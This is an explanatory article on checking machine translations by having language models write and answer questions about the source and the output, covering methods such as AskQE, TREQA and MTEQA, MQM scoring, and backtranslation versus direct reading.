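# Checking machine translations and other generated text by asking and answering questions

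## Checking a translation without knowing both languages

Machine translation lets people write to readers whose language they do not know, but they cannot check what they send. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. An English speaker who follows the official health guidance uses a translation program to share it with a Spanish-speaking neighbour who has no access to it. The translation may be fine, or it may tell the neighbour to do something the guidance warns against, and the English speaker cannot tell which.

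One way for an English speaker to check a translation they can't read is a short reading test. A language model writes questions about the English text, answers them once from the English and once from the translation, and shows the English speaker where the answers differ. Researchers first automated this kind of check for summaries and later applied it to translation.

In the neighbour's case, the English guidance is the source text and the Spanish paragraph is the output. The English speaker is the sender and the neighbour is the recipient. Of the two languages, the sender knows only that of the source text, and the recipient knows only that of the translation.

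The sender of a message knows what it should say, including the number of days and the names of the drugs, but can't read the translation. The recipient can read the translation and will notice broken grammar or a sentence that makes no sense, but can't see that a number in a well-formed sentence is wrong or that the program dropped a sentence. Bad prose gives little warning of such errors, because neural translation systems tend to write fluently even where they get the meaning wrong. *Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions* (Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues, 2021) starts from this observation. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) cites a 2017 report in *Ha'aretz* about a Palestinian whom Israel arrested after Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them". Whoever acted on that translation could read it, but couldn't tell from it that the original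 was a greeting.

### What a score or a highlighted word tells the sender

Developers usually grade a translation program by comparing its output with a reference translation, a trusted human translation of the same text. The sender doesn't have one, so they need a reference-free method, which uses only the source text and the output. Researchers call predicting a translation's quality in this way quality estimation. Most quality estimation systems return a single number for each passage, and some also mark the words they classify as wrong.

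Judging such numbers requires something to compare them with, and the most respected comparison is a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained annotators read the output against the source text, mark every stretch that contains an error, and give each error a type and a severity. Fixed weights then turn the marks into a score. In *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) used two versions of the scheme, one from Google and one from the translation company Unbabel, for the 2021 round of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation.

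| Severity | Penalty in Google's version | Penalty in Unbabel's version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | no such level | 10 |
| Major | 5, or 25 if the passage is too garbled to annotate | 5 |
| Minor | 1, or 0.1 for punctuation | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | no such level |

Google's version adds up the penalties, so that 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible score for a segment, which is usually one sentence. Unbabel's version also allows for length. With $c$ critical, $m$ major and $n$ minor errors in a segment of $t$ tokens (roughly, words), the score is

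$$\text{MQM} = 100\left(1 - \frac{10c + 5m + n}{t}\right).$$

A 25-word sentence with one minor error scores 96, and the same sentence with one critical error scores 60. Critical errors change the meaning in a way that could mislead or harm the reader, and these are the errors the sender most needs to know about. Google's version has no separate level for them, so a serious grammar mistake and a wrong dose can carry the same five-point penalty.

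Expert annotators don't agree especially well on single sentences either. Freitag and colleagues report that when an Unbabel annotator marked English-to-German translations that Google's annotators had already marked, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21, although both put the translation systems in much the same order. Automatic scores now do well when judged against these rather inconsistent human scores. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) ranked human evaluators and automatic metrics together on several years of WMT test sets, and the results suggest that the metrics may have caught up with people.

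Even an accurate quality score is of little help to the sender, because it doesn't show what is wrong. In preparing their study of the neighbour's case, Ki and colleagues had a program translate their Spanish texts back into English, then rated that step with two quality estimation systems. One gave 0.860 and the other 0.962. Someone unfamiliar with these scales can't use those figures to make a decision, and a passage with a high score can still contain a wrong dose.

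Highlighted errors are more specific, but they are marked in a language the sender cannot read. A sender who sees a Spanish word in red learns that something is wrong with it, but not what it means, what it should have meant, or whether the mistake would harm the neighbour. Omissions are worse still, because the Spanish has no word to highlight.

The obvious way for senders to check a translation they can't read is backtranslation, in which a program translates the output back into the source language. But an odd phrase in the result may have come from the second translation rather than the first. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found backtranslation alone to be an unreliable measure of quality. The sender also has to compare two English texts line by line, and many of the differences will be harmless rewording.

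### Questions with two sets of answers

Suppose the guidance tells people to stay at home for ten days after their first symptoms, but the Spanish translation has *dos días* (two days). A language model reads the English and writes the question "How long should people stay at home?" It then answers the question from the source text. This source answer, "ten days", is treated as correct. The model also answers the question from the output, or from a backtranslation of it, which gives the output answer, "two days". The sender sees the question and both answers in English, and knows the neighbour would have believed the guidance was to stay at home for two days.

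Ki and colleagues hypothesize that a translation is unreliable if key questions about the source text get different answers from the source and from the translation. They compare their method with teach-back, in which a doctor checks that a patient has understood instructions by asking the patient to repeat them in their own words. The comparison is only partly apt, because in teach-back the person who answers is the one who will act on the message. Here a model answers in that person's place, so the test is only as good as the model's questions and its reading of the text.

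### Reading tests for people

People took such tests before models could. Pfafflin (1965) ran a study for Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*. Readers were given passages from a Russian electrical engineering journal, some translated by IBM's machine system and some by humans. They took comprehension tests on the passages and also judged how clear individual sentences were. The study predates the 1993 Japanese one that Krubiński and colleagues credit as the first.

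For the Japanese study, *Evaluation of MT Systems by TOEFL*, Tomita, Shirai and colleagues (1993) took reading passages from a guide to the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, and ran them through three commercial English-to-Japanese programs. People translated the multiple-choice questions by hand. Sixty native speakers of Japanese then took the translated test as a test of Japanese, 20 for each program. The best program scored the equivalent of 477 out of a possible 677 TOEFL points, and the other two scored in the same range.

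The test's problems are at least as instructive as its scores. The students were unpaid and found the machine's Japanese painful to read, and some did not try. Scores rose markedly in a second round with prizes. Two readers of the same program's output got 28 and 19 of 30 questions right, so an average over 20 people was unreliable. The name of a bacterium, *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, stayed in English in both a passage and its question, so students could find the right answer by matching the letters. Elsewhere, the person who translated the questions chose a different Japanese word from the program's, and readers who had understood the passage could not tell which answer was right. Both of these faults come from the wording, and an automatic test has to deal with them too.

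Fuji (1999), in *Evaluation Experiment for Reading Comprehension of Machine Translation Outputs*, asked what a developer should fix first. Fuji took the raw output of an English-to-Japanese program and corrected it by hand in stages, producing seven versions of each text. About 500 university students each read only one version. For a newspaper article on coffee and heart attacks, readers of the first two versions answered under about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and readers of the other five answered over about 75 per cent correctly. The only statistically significant increase came at the third version, where Fuji had corrected compound expressions other than nouns.

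Other students rated how understandable the same texts were, and their ratings followed a different pattern, rising gradually from about 2.1 to about 3.0 on a four-point scale. Many readers of the middle versions found the text unnatural and hard to follow, yet students tested on those versions answered most of the questions correctly. Readers' sense of having understood is evidently a poor guide to what they have learned, at least for the clumsy output of the 1990s. With today's fluent output, readers could easily make the opposite mistake and feel sure of a text that is wrong.

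Jones, Gibson and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Human Readability of Machine Generated Text*, ran three experiments for the US Department of Defense on speech recognition and Arabic-to-English translation. In 2011 Jan Berka, Martin Černý and Ondřej Bojar had annotators write three yes/no questions in Czech for each of a set of English texts, and found that other readers' accuracy differed between translation programs. Weiss and Ahrenberg tried the same design on Polish-to-English translation in 2012 and found that outputs with more errors led to fewer correct answers, as any such test has to assume. In 2016 Scarton and Specia took a set of German reading exercises, had professionals translate the questions into English, and tested readers on machine translations of whole documents.

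None of this became routine. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, give two reasons. People had to write every question and check every answer, and it was simpler to ask raters for a judgment. The question writers also had not seen the translations under test, so they could not aim at likely errors and would have had to cover every key point in the text to catch them all.

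### MTEQA: automatic questions, but from a reference

In 2021, Krubiński and colleagues automated both the asking and the answering with a metric called MTEQA (Machine Translation Evaluation with Question Answering). The program starts with a reference translation and picks out short phrases that carry key information. For each phrase, it writes a question that the phrase answers. It then looks for an answer to the same question in the machine translation, compares the two answers as strings of characters or words, and averages the results over all the questions.

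In the paper's example, the reference translation has Salahudin sending the sick Richard some plum fruit kept in the snow. In the output, Salahuddin sends "some aloof". When asked where the fruit was kept, the program finds "in the snow" in both texts. When asked what Salahudin sent, it finds "Plum fruit" in the reference and "some aloof" in the output, which exposes the error. When asked who sent it, the program finds two spellings of the same name, which a strict comparison would also count as an error.

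The questions came from T5, a Google language model that another developer had trained further on SQuAD, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. By itself, T5 produced only about two questions per segment. Krubiński and colleagues added phrases found through grammatical patterns and name recognition, which raised the number to about seven and improved the results. For translation into English, the best of their 16 variants had an average correlation of 0.905 with human ratings of whole translation systems, compared with 0.854 for BLEU, the long-standing measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference.

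Those ratings came from an older procedure in which raters give each translation one overall number. The advantage disappeared when MTEQA was tested against MQM annotations by experts, which were available for eight systems in each of two language pairs. For Chinese to English, MTEQA correlated with the experts at 0.63 and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, at 0.89.

In a wider test at WMT21, Freitag and colleagues counted how often each metric ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as expert MQM annotators did. On news texts, MTEQA agreed with the annotators in 70.5 per cent of cases and came 13th of 18 metrics, behind BLEU at 74.1 per cent. On transcripts of TED talks, it had the same accuracy and came ninth. These placings are rough because MTEQA covered only one or two of the three language pairs.

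The organisers also built sets of hard cases. One had 177 pairs of translations, and in each pair one translation reversed a negation or turned praise into blame. MTEQA scored the translation without the error higher in 106 pairs, not far above chance, though the best metric did so in only 132. For another set, the organisers replaced a word in human translations with its opposite. Most of the neural metrics scored the unaltered version higher almost every time, while MTEQA did so in about two-thirds of cases, probably because its score cannot change when no question involves the altered word.

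The larger obstacle for a lay reader, though, is the reference translation, and WMT21 showed that even professionals can't always rely on one. The first reference for the Chinese-to-English talks was worse than every machine translation in the competition, averaging more than one major error per segment. Using that reference, MTEQA ordered 47 per cent of the system pairs correctly, and no metric did better than chance. The organisers bought a new reference, and MTEQA rose to 74 per cent, the best result of the 13 metrics in that comparison, so its questions evidently can work well when the text they come from is right.

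The sender does have a text that is right by definition, the source text. Krubiński and colleagues proposed writing the questions from the source as the next step, without using a reference. This is difficult because the two sets of answers then come from texts in different languages. Two groups published solutions in April 2025, both using large language models. AskQE, by Ki and colleagues, is for a sender in the neighbour's position. It works on single English sentences, mostly about health, and gets the answers about the translation from a backtranslation, so everything the sender sees is in English.

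TREQA, by Fernandes and colleagues, ranks competing translations of whole paragraphs, chiefly literary ones, with or without a reference translation. They tested it on translation into English from languages such as Polish, Japanese and Russian. The questions were always in English, and without a reference the model had to find its source answers directly in the foreign text. An English reader of those translations is in the recipient's position, while AskQE serves the sender, so the two systems cover both people who might want to check a message. Both systems relied on models from 2024, AskQE chiefly on Meta's Llama-3 70B and TREQA on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B, all far behind the models of late 2026.

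## Writing the questions

AskQE uses three models to turn an English sentence into questions. Suppose the sentence is "Take two tablets after breakfast for five days," from a medicine leaflet.

OpenAI's GPT-4o first breaks the sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For the leaflet, these might be "The patient should take two tablets," "The tablets should be taken after breakfast," and "The course lasts five days." Language models can also add guesses, so GPT-4o might list "The tablets treat an infection."

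A much smaller model then checks whether the sentence entails each fact, meaning that the fact must be true whenever the sentence is. The model labels each fact as entailed or contradictory, and AskQE discards the contradictory ones. There is no third label for a statement that the sentence neither supports nor rules out, so the guess about an infection could get either label. Ki and colleagues developed the method on 971 English sentences related to COVID-19. GPT-4o found an average of 3.61 facts per sentence, of which 3.08 remained after the check.

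Finally, Llama-3 70B receives the sentence, the surviving facts, two worked examples and an instruction to write a list of relevant questions. It writes 3.37 questions on average for a sentence of about 25 words. For the leaflet, the questions might cover how many tablets the patient should take, when, and for how long. The instruction doesn't require one question per fact, or questions about the most important facts first.

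For all 971 sentences, GPT-4o's part of the preparation took 20 minutes and cost 98 cents, and the entailment check took 73 seconds on one graphics card.

### Do the facts help?

Ki and colleagues compared this procedure with two others. In the simplest, the model receives only the sentence. In the other, it also receives the sentence's semantic roles, which are labels for who does what to whom, and when, where and how. In the leaflet, "two tablets" is the thing taken and "after breakfast" is a time. With Llama-3 70B writing the questions, the three variants compare as follows.

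| What the model sees | Questions per sentence | Answerability (out of 100) | Average similarity of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 5.03 | 86.14 | 0.520 |
| Sentence and semantic roles | 5.05 | 88.31 | 0.574 |
| Sentence and atomic facts | 3.37 | 92.92 | 0.634 |

Answerability is an automatic estimate of whether the source text contains an answer to the question. It comes from SelfCheckGPT, a tool for detecting statements that a language model has made up. Llama writes fewer questions when it is given the list of facts, but the questions stay closer to the text.

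The last column is harder to interpret because Ki and colleagues call it diversity and treat a high number as a merit, but describe it as the average similarity between the questions about a sentence. If that description is right, the version they chose writes the most repetitive questions of all 15 combinations of model and variant they tried. Some of their printed examples are repetitive. For a sentence about Thailand using an app and SIM cards to enforce travellers' quarantine, the model wrote one question about what Thailand was using for all travellers and another about what it was using to enforce their quarantine. The source answer to both was "An app and SIM cards", so the second question checked nothing new.

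The semantic roles may have done poorly partly because they were badly labelled. The worked example in the prompt marks "depending on the specific coronavirus" as an expression of time. In the full set of 971 sentences about health and travel restrictions, GPT-4o labelled 303 expressions of time but only seven negations, which seems very few for text on those subjects.

A better test of the variants is whether their questions separate serious errors from harmless ones. Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o put errors of known kinds into good translations, then scored the word overlap between the source answers and the output answers from 0 to 1. With useful questions, a translation with a misspelling should score high and one with a reversed meaning should score low. For Spanish, the gap between these scores was 0.206 when Llama-3 70B wrote questions from the sentence alone, 0.225 with the roles and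 0.365 with the facts.

How much the facts help depends on the model. With Yi-1.5 9B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI, adding them increased the gap from 0.091 to 0.269. With Google's Gemma-2 27B, the gap was 0.121 without the facts and 0.116 with them. It is unclear why a list of facts helps one model so much and the other not at all, and anyone building such a check on a newer model would have to test this again.

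The entailment check matters less than the facts themselves. When Ki and colleagues reran the test without it, the average gap between minor and critical errors, measured by word overlap, was 0.143, compared with 0.144 with the check. The check made a noticeable difference only when they counted identical answers, widening the gap from 0.121 to 0.137. They concluded that it makes the scores more sensitive to how serious an error is, but these results suggest it adds little. Still, it takes almost no extra resources, so there is little reason to leave it out.

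### What the questions ask about

Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the questions into ten types, using a scheme Cao and Wang published in 2021. Five of the types cover 92 per cent of the questions.

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extent or quantity | 24.6% | How many COVID-19 cases were reported today? |
| Concept | 23.6% | What is another name for paracetamol? |
| Verification (yes or no) | 15.7% | Is Europe the new epicenter of the pandemic? |
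| Cause | 14.4% | What is the cause of COVID-19? |
| Procedure | 14.0% | What hygiene practices should be followed on a plane? |

The rest ask about consequences, examples, comparisons, choices between options, and opinions. Ki and colleagues attribute this mix to the material, since articles and announcements about COVID-19 are full of figures and medical terms. The mix suits the sender of a health message, who has good reason to worry about numbers. A model would presumably write a different mix of questions about a contract or a letter of complaint.

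Yes/no questions are probably the weakest of the common types. A question such as "Should the patient take the tablets after breakfast?" already contains the source's claim, so a model may answer "yes" even if the translation is vague about the time. "When should the patient take the tablets?" requires the model to find the time in the text.

Some of the generated questions are bad. For the fragment "or if you have high blood pressure", the model produced "What might does he have?", which is ungrammatical and refers to a man the fragment doesn't mention. Another sentence says that a survey of treatments excludes, among others, the many candidates still in Phase I trials. The model generated a question about who was excluded from Phase I trials, which gets the sentence wrong, but the question still received a source answer, "Numerous treatment candidates". A high answerability score therefore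 gives some protection against questions about things the text never mentions, but much less against questions based on a misreading of the text.

### Lost, altered and added content

Even a well-written question can only check what it asks about, which depends on the text it came from. Suppose a program translates the leaflet into Spanish, and the Spanish means "Take two tablets for nine days and avoid milk." The translation leaves out breakfast, changes the number of days and adds a warning about milk.

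| Question | Which text would prompt it | Source answer | Output answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should the patient take? | Either | Two | Two |
| When should the patient take them? | Source | After breakfast | No answer |
| For how many days? | Either | Five | Nine |
| What should the patient avoid? | Output | No answer | Milk |

Questions generated only from the source would miss the added warning about milk, because nothing in the source prompts a question about what the patient should avoid. Generating them only from the output would expose that warning, since the source doesn't mention milk, but would miss the omitted detail about breakfast. Either method could expose the wrong number of days. Programs that check summaries often generate questions from the output, because a summary is supposed to leave things out and the main concern is made-up content.

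AskQE takes its questions only from the source, so it finds additions by accident. Ki and colleagues give an example. The English source includes the phrase "mandatory real-name registration for public transit cards", and they had GPT-4o change the Spanish translation so that travellers had to register both their name and address. AskQE had generated two questions. For "Is real-name registration mandatory for public transit cards?", the answer was "Yes" from both the source and the backtranslation. For "What is mandatory for public transit cards?", the answer was "Real-name registration" from the source and "Registration with real name and address" from the backtranslation. The second question exposed the addition only because it was open-ended enough for the answer to include the extra words.

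A broader question, such as "What should the patient do?", might reveal all three errors in the leaflet at once. But its answers would be whole sentences, and two correct translations can word a whole sentence quite differently. The sender would then have to compare two English texts and decide which differences matter, much as with a plain backtranslation. A narrow question checks only one detail, but its short answer is easy to compare.

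This makes coverage a problem even for errors that source questions can detect. If the model asks how many tablets to take and when, but not for how long, the nine days go unchecked. In another example from Ki and colleagues, the English says that a mouse virus is related to a human coronavirus and a bovine one, and the altered Chinese replaces the bovine virus with a pig virus. The model wrote three questions. Two asked about the human virus and the organs that the mouse virus infects, and their answers did not reveal the change. The third asked about the bovine virus and revealed the change because the backtranslation contained no answer.

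Three or four questions can cover much of a 25-word sentence if they don't repeat each other. But if a paragraph contains 30 separate details and the model asks about ten of them, the other 20 go unchecked, and the sender can't tell which ones they are without going back to the source.

### Showing the model the translations

One response is to show the model the translations before it writes the questions. TREQA can write questions with or without the competing translations, which Fernandes and colleagues call candidates. For candidate-agnostic questions, the model sees the source text, the reference translation, or both. For candidate-aware questions, it also sees all the candidates. If one version of the leaflet says five days and another says nine, the model can use that difference to choose a question about the number of days.

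The prompt gives the model the role of an expert teacher who designs reading comprehension questions. The model must write each question together with its answer, which should be a key phrase, concept or entity from the original passage that could help reveal an error in the candidates.

Fernandes and colleagues tested both kinds of question on 180 pairs of translated literary paragraphs. Experts had said which translation in each pair they preferred, and the table gives the percentage of pairs in which TREQA ranked the same one higher. Guessing would match the experts about 50% of the time.

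| Model | Source only, candidates hidden | Source only, candidates shown | With reference, candidates hidden | With reference, candidates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1 | 55.0 | 63.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

Seeing the candidates helped GPT-4o but hurt Claude. Without a reference, which is the sender's situation, Qwen lost 11 points, or 20 of the 180 pairs. Results were more consistent on a second set, taken from German, French and Russian novels, where experts had chosen between Google Translate and a human translator. There, seeing the candidates helped all three models in all three languages, by 0.7 to 7.3 points, though five of the nine results were still below 50 per cent.

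Fernandes and colleagues partly explain Qwen's fall by checking whether the answers to TREQA's questions contained the words that experts had marked as errors in the 180 pairs. When Qwen saw the candidates, its answers shared more text with the marked passages but contained a whole marked passage less often. Across the models, accuracy rose with the share of errors that the answers contained in full.

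The results also depend on chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Each run therefore produces different questions, which find different errors. Fernandes and colleagues ran Qwen models of three sizes five times each. Showing the candidates made the smallest model worse but raised the average accuracy of the two larger ones. It also made the largest model's results on the 180 pairs vary much less between runs, probably because the differences between the candidates limit what there is to ask. One of the runs on those pairs reached nearly 70 per cent, well above any figure in the table. Even with the randomness switched off, tiny differences in how the graphics card did its arithmetic could change the questions. Any single figure in the table might therefore be partly due to chance, and Fernandes and colleagues suspect that Claude's better result with the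 candidates hidden is.

A model that is shown a faulty translation may repeat its errors in the questions. Suppose it reads the leaflet's bad translation and asks, "How many tablets should the patient take each day during the nine-day course?" Both texts give the answer "two", so the check misses the wrong number of days in the question. Fernandes and colleagues found questions with inherited errors when they went through Qwen's failures by hand. They also found questions about an error that both candidates shared, which are useless for choosing between them. When the model wrote its own answers, it often copied them from whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so TREQA discards those answers and works them out again from the source or reference.

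Candidate-aware questions also don't solve the problem of additions, at least with the current prompt. The prompt requires answers to come from the original passage, and the leaflet contains nothing about milk. A model that followed this instruction couldn't ask about the milk warning, even though the warning is in its input.

AskQE doesn't show the translation to the model that writes the questions, even when there is only one translation to check. It could show the model a backtranslation, but the questions might then inherit errors from it. Questions that depend only on the source can also be reused. A clinic that sends out the same leaflet in Spanish, Hindi and Tagalog can write the questions once, check them by hand and use them for all three translations.

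### Questions written by experts

People can also write a single set of questions to use for every text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for literary translation in *LITRANSPROQA*. They argue that existing metrics overrate machine translations by rewarding mechanical accuracy over artistic expression. A translated novel can keep every name and number but lose the author's voice, and questions with short factual answers won't reveal that.

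In one metric, a language model answers questions that draw on the knowledge of professional translators. One such question might be, "Does the translation keep the author's voice?"

This is more like a marking scheme than a reading test. The question is about the translation itself and the model has to make a judgment, so there is no source answer to compare with an output answer. In AskQE and TREQA, the model mostly has to find a phrase in a text, which is easier and which a reader can check.

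A fixed list avoids several of the problems above. The questions are the same on every run, they can't inherit an error from a translation, and a translator can remove bad ones before anyone uses them. The list can also catch additions, which source-based questions find only by luck, if it includes a question about whether the translator added anything.

Nobody can write a question in advance about a detail in a particular leaflet, such as an instruction to take tablets for five days. If the translation gives nine days instead, a general question about accuracy leaves the model to find the error by itself. Even if the model finds it, the sender learns only that the translation is inaccurate, not that the neighbour will take the tablets for nine days.

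## Answering the questions from the source and from the output

To get the source answers, AskQE gives Llama-3 70B the English sentence and the whole list of questions, and asks for a list of answers based on the sentence. For the output answers, it runs the same prompt with the backtranslation in place of the sentence. The model, questions and instructions stay the same, so a change in an answer is most likely due to a difference between the two texts.

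Comparing the answers only works if the model answers from the text it is given. AskQE's questions included "What is the cause of COVID-19?" and "What is another name for paracetamol?", which a large language model can answer without reading the text. If a translation wrongly gives the cause of COVID-19 as a bacterium, a model that relies on its training will still answer "a virus" for both the source and the translation. The sender will see that the answers match and send the message.

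Omissions are especially easy to hide in this way. One sentence that Ki and colleagues used gives the genome size of coronaviruses as 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases, and GPT-4o removed the lower figure from the Spanish translation. When asked for the lower limit, Llama answered "26.4 kilobases" from the source and "31.7 kilobases" from the backtranslation. The second answer is wrong, because the backtranslation no longer gave a lower limit, but the mismatch exposed the error. If Llama had filled the gap with the true figure, which could well have been in its training data, the answers would have matched.

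AskQE's prompt does little to prevent this. It doesn't tell the model to ignore outside knowledge, or what to write when the text doesn't answer the question, and every question in its two worked examples has an answer. Llama sometimes output "Unknown" anyway, for instance when a backtranslation omitted the number of people in Phase II trials. Telling the model to write "not stated" in such cases would be an easy improvement.

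In several printed examples, Llama did answer from the text, even when the text was absurd. A misspelling had turned the Spanish for "chest" into a word meaning "I can", and Llama answered that a symptom was "in the center of my can". In another case, GPT-4o had swapped the patients with underlying illnesses and those without, and Llama's answers swapped 2,692 and 4,470 to match. But these few examples can't show how often Llama does this.

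TREQA is stricter when the text is in English. Its prompt requires each answer to be a short phrase copied word for word from the passage, a rule Fernandes and colleagues chose to stop the model from inventing plausible answers. They still found answers among Qwen's failures that the model had inferred and the passage did not support.

Answering the questions seems to need a less capable model than writing them. Fernandes and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen to answer the questions, but kept the 72-billion-parameter version to write them. On the 180 pairs of literary paragraphs, agreement with the experts fell from 64.4 to 61.1 per cent when the method used a reference translation, but rose from 46.7 to 55.0 per cent when it didn't.

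One variant of the method relies on general knowledge instead of excluding it. *SIMQA* (Han, Carpuat and Boyd-Graber, 2022) tested programs that start translating a sentence before it is finished, as an interpreter does. It used quiz questions in Polish and Spanish whose clues get progressively easier. One program translated each question into English word by word, and another interrupted to answer as soon as it was confident enough. The score estimates the chance of beating an average human player, so early correct answers earn more. When the translation program waited longer before starting on the Polish, its translations kept improving by the standard measures, but the quiz score peaked at a wait of nine words and was lower at twelve. The quiz is a good test of whether enough of the meaning arrives in time, but it would be a poor way to check a leaflet, because the answering program can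 get the answer from one clue even if another was mistranslated.

### Source answers copied from a translation

The source answers need as much care as the output answers because the check treats them as correct. In TREQA, the model that writes the questions also drafts the answers, and it often copies them from the first translation in its prompt. Suppose a Spanish leaflet specifies five days, the first English translation has nine, and the second has five. If the model copies "nine days" as the source answer, the bad translation passes and the good one fails.

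Fernandes and colleagues measured the effect by changing the order of the translations in the prompt. TREQA's accuracy rose sharply when the translation that the experts preferred came first, and fell below chance when the worse one did. The bias was strongest when the model had the source but no reference, presumably because copying an English phrase is easier than translating a foreign one.

When TREQA answers the questions again using only the source or reference, the model cannot copy from a competing translation. The same model also writes both sets of answers, which removes some differences in style between them.

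Regenerating the source answers works less well without a reference, when the model has to draw them from a foreign-language text. The new answers were much wordier than those from the English translations and contained far fewer names, so a correct translation can easily look wrong when compared with them.

### Two ways across the language barrier

AskQE handles the language difference by translating the output back into the source language. The model could instead read the translation directly. This removes the second translation program and any errors it might add or hide, but the check then depends on how well the model understands the target language, such as Spanish, Hindi or Tagalog.

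Ki and colleagues chose backtranslation because they expected a model to answer less accurately across languages, which would make answers differ even where the translation was right. They compared the two routes on the translations in which GPT-4o had planted errors. On the direct route, the two sets of answers were in different languages, so they couldn't be compared by counting shared words. Ki and colleagues scored the answers with SentenceBERT, a neural network that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. The table averages the scores over the five kinds of minor error and the three kinds of critical error.

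| Language of the translation | Backtranslation, minor errors | Backtranslation, critical errors | Direct reading, minor errors | Direct reading, critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.254 | 0.239 |
| French | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.239 | 0.227 |
| Hindi | 0.889 | 0.838 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Tagalog | 0.901 | 0.838 | 0.236 | 0.216 |
| Chinese | 0.878 | 0.816 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

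A useful check gives critical errors clearly lower scores than minor ones. The difference is 0.05 to 0.07 with backtranslation but only 0.01 to 0.02 with direct reading, and Ki and colleagues conclude that backtranslation works better.

However, the comparison is hardly fair to direct reading. A Spanish translation whose only fault is a misspelling should produce nearly all the right answers, yet it scored 0.263, probably because SentenceBERT gives low ratings to pairs such as "ten days" and *diez días*, regardless of what the model understood. Hindi and Chinese, which don't use the Latin alphabet, scored lowest. Because all the scores were near the bottom of the scale, the differences between them were bound to be small. Relative to the scores, the differences were larger with direct reading for Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. A better test would have the model read the Spanish and answer in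 English.

TREQA's prompt for foreign texts has the model answer in English, and Fernandes and colleagues measured how much worse this makes the answers. They gave Qwen2.5-72B human-written English questions from XQuAD, a set of paragraphs available in several languages. When the model copied phrases from the English paragraphs, its answers had a word overlap of 0.77 with the correct ones. When it answered in English from the German or Chinese versions, the overlap was 0.36, and from the Russian it was 0.32.

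Most of that fall also occurred when Fernandes and colleagues used the same prompt on the English paragraphs, where the overlap was 0.46. The prompt lets the model phrase its own answers, and these were more than twice as long as the copied ones. Reading a foreign text accounts for only the remaining 0.10 to 0.14.

Earlier models were bad at using a source in another language. In *Lost in the Source Language* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade English-to-German translations and compared its grades with those of experts. The correlation for single sentences was 0.284 when the model saw a reference translation, 0.212 when it saw the English source instead, and 0.255 when it saw both, so adding the source to the reference made the grades worse. Researchers remain wary of comparing answers across languages. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of how the language of a question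 affects the facts a model retrieves, avoids such comparisons because a model's judgments of them may be less reliable.

Nobody seems to have rerun AskQE's comparison with a newer model, but a 2026 experiment on farm machinery manuals tests the same two approaches without the questions. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, made 5,332 test items from translated passages in 24 languages, planting one error in each, such as 300 hours for 30, or "should" for "must". EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, either translated the passage back into English or compared it with the English original and reported any difference. Oksanen trained a separate copy of the model for each task, using other manuals from the same manufacturer, and also trained the comparison copy on planted errors.

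| Share of planted errors that showed up (missing conditions left out) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | 87% | 67% |
| Direct reading | 22% | 90% |

Before training, backtranslation was far ahead, partly because the untrained model often didn't follow the required answer format, and Oksanen counted any such reply as a missed error. After training, backtranslation fell behind. The 90 per cent figure overstates the model's ability, since it was trained on the same types of error and most of its alarms on real Finnish translations were false. But if a model this small can learn to compare 24 languages directly with English, AskQE's reason for avoiding direct reading looks weaker than it did in 2025.

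### Errors that disappear on the way back

The drop from 87 to 67 per cent is the more worrying result for AskQE because it contradicts an argument the method relies on. Ki and colleagues argue that a good program is unlikely to hide an error and may at worst add new ones, which would make the check too cautious.

Their own figures don't quite support this. They gave GPT-4 the correct translation, the version with a critical error and the backtranslation, and asked whether the error was still identifiable. It was identifiable in 87.8 per cent of cases where GPT-4o had added information, 86.6 per cent where it had left something out and 90.2 per cent where it had altered the meaning. The lowest figure was 82.8 per cent, for omissions in Tagalog. On average, GPT-4 could not find about one critical error in eight in the backtranslation, which AskQE uses to answer questions about the output.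 GPT-4 will have misjudged some of these, but where the error really was missing from the backtranslation, no question could have revealed it.

A translation program can repair an error when translating back into English, because it has learned to produce likely English as well as to follow the foreign text. One example that Ki and colleagues gave GPT-4o turns a sentence about relieving pain with medicines into one about relieving pleasure. A program translating this back could produce an odd phrase that matches the Spanish or a common one that almost matches. If it writes "relieve the pain", the error no longer shows in the English.

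Literal translation can have the same effect. Oksanen cites early work in which the idiom "tit for tat" was translated badly but came back perfectly. A program that translates an idiom word for word can translate it back the same way, so the sender sees the correct English phrase even though the recipient gets nonsense.

Oksanen sorted the backtranslations by what happened to the planted error. Before training, again excluding missing conditions, 87 per cent still contained the error, 5 per cent restored the original meaning, and 8 per cent were too garbled to tell. Training raised the share that restored the original meaning to 23 per cent. The share of errors preserved fell most for weakened obligations, from 94 per cent to 30 per cent, so a "should" in the translation usually no longer appeared in the English.

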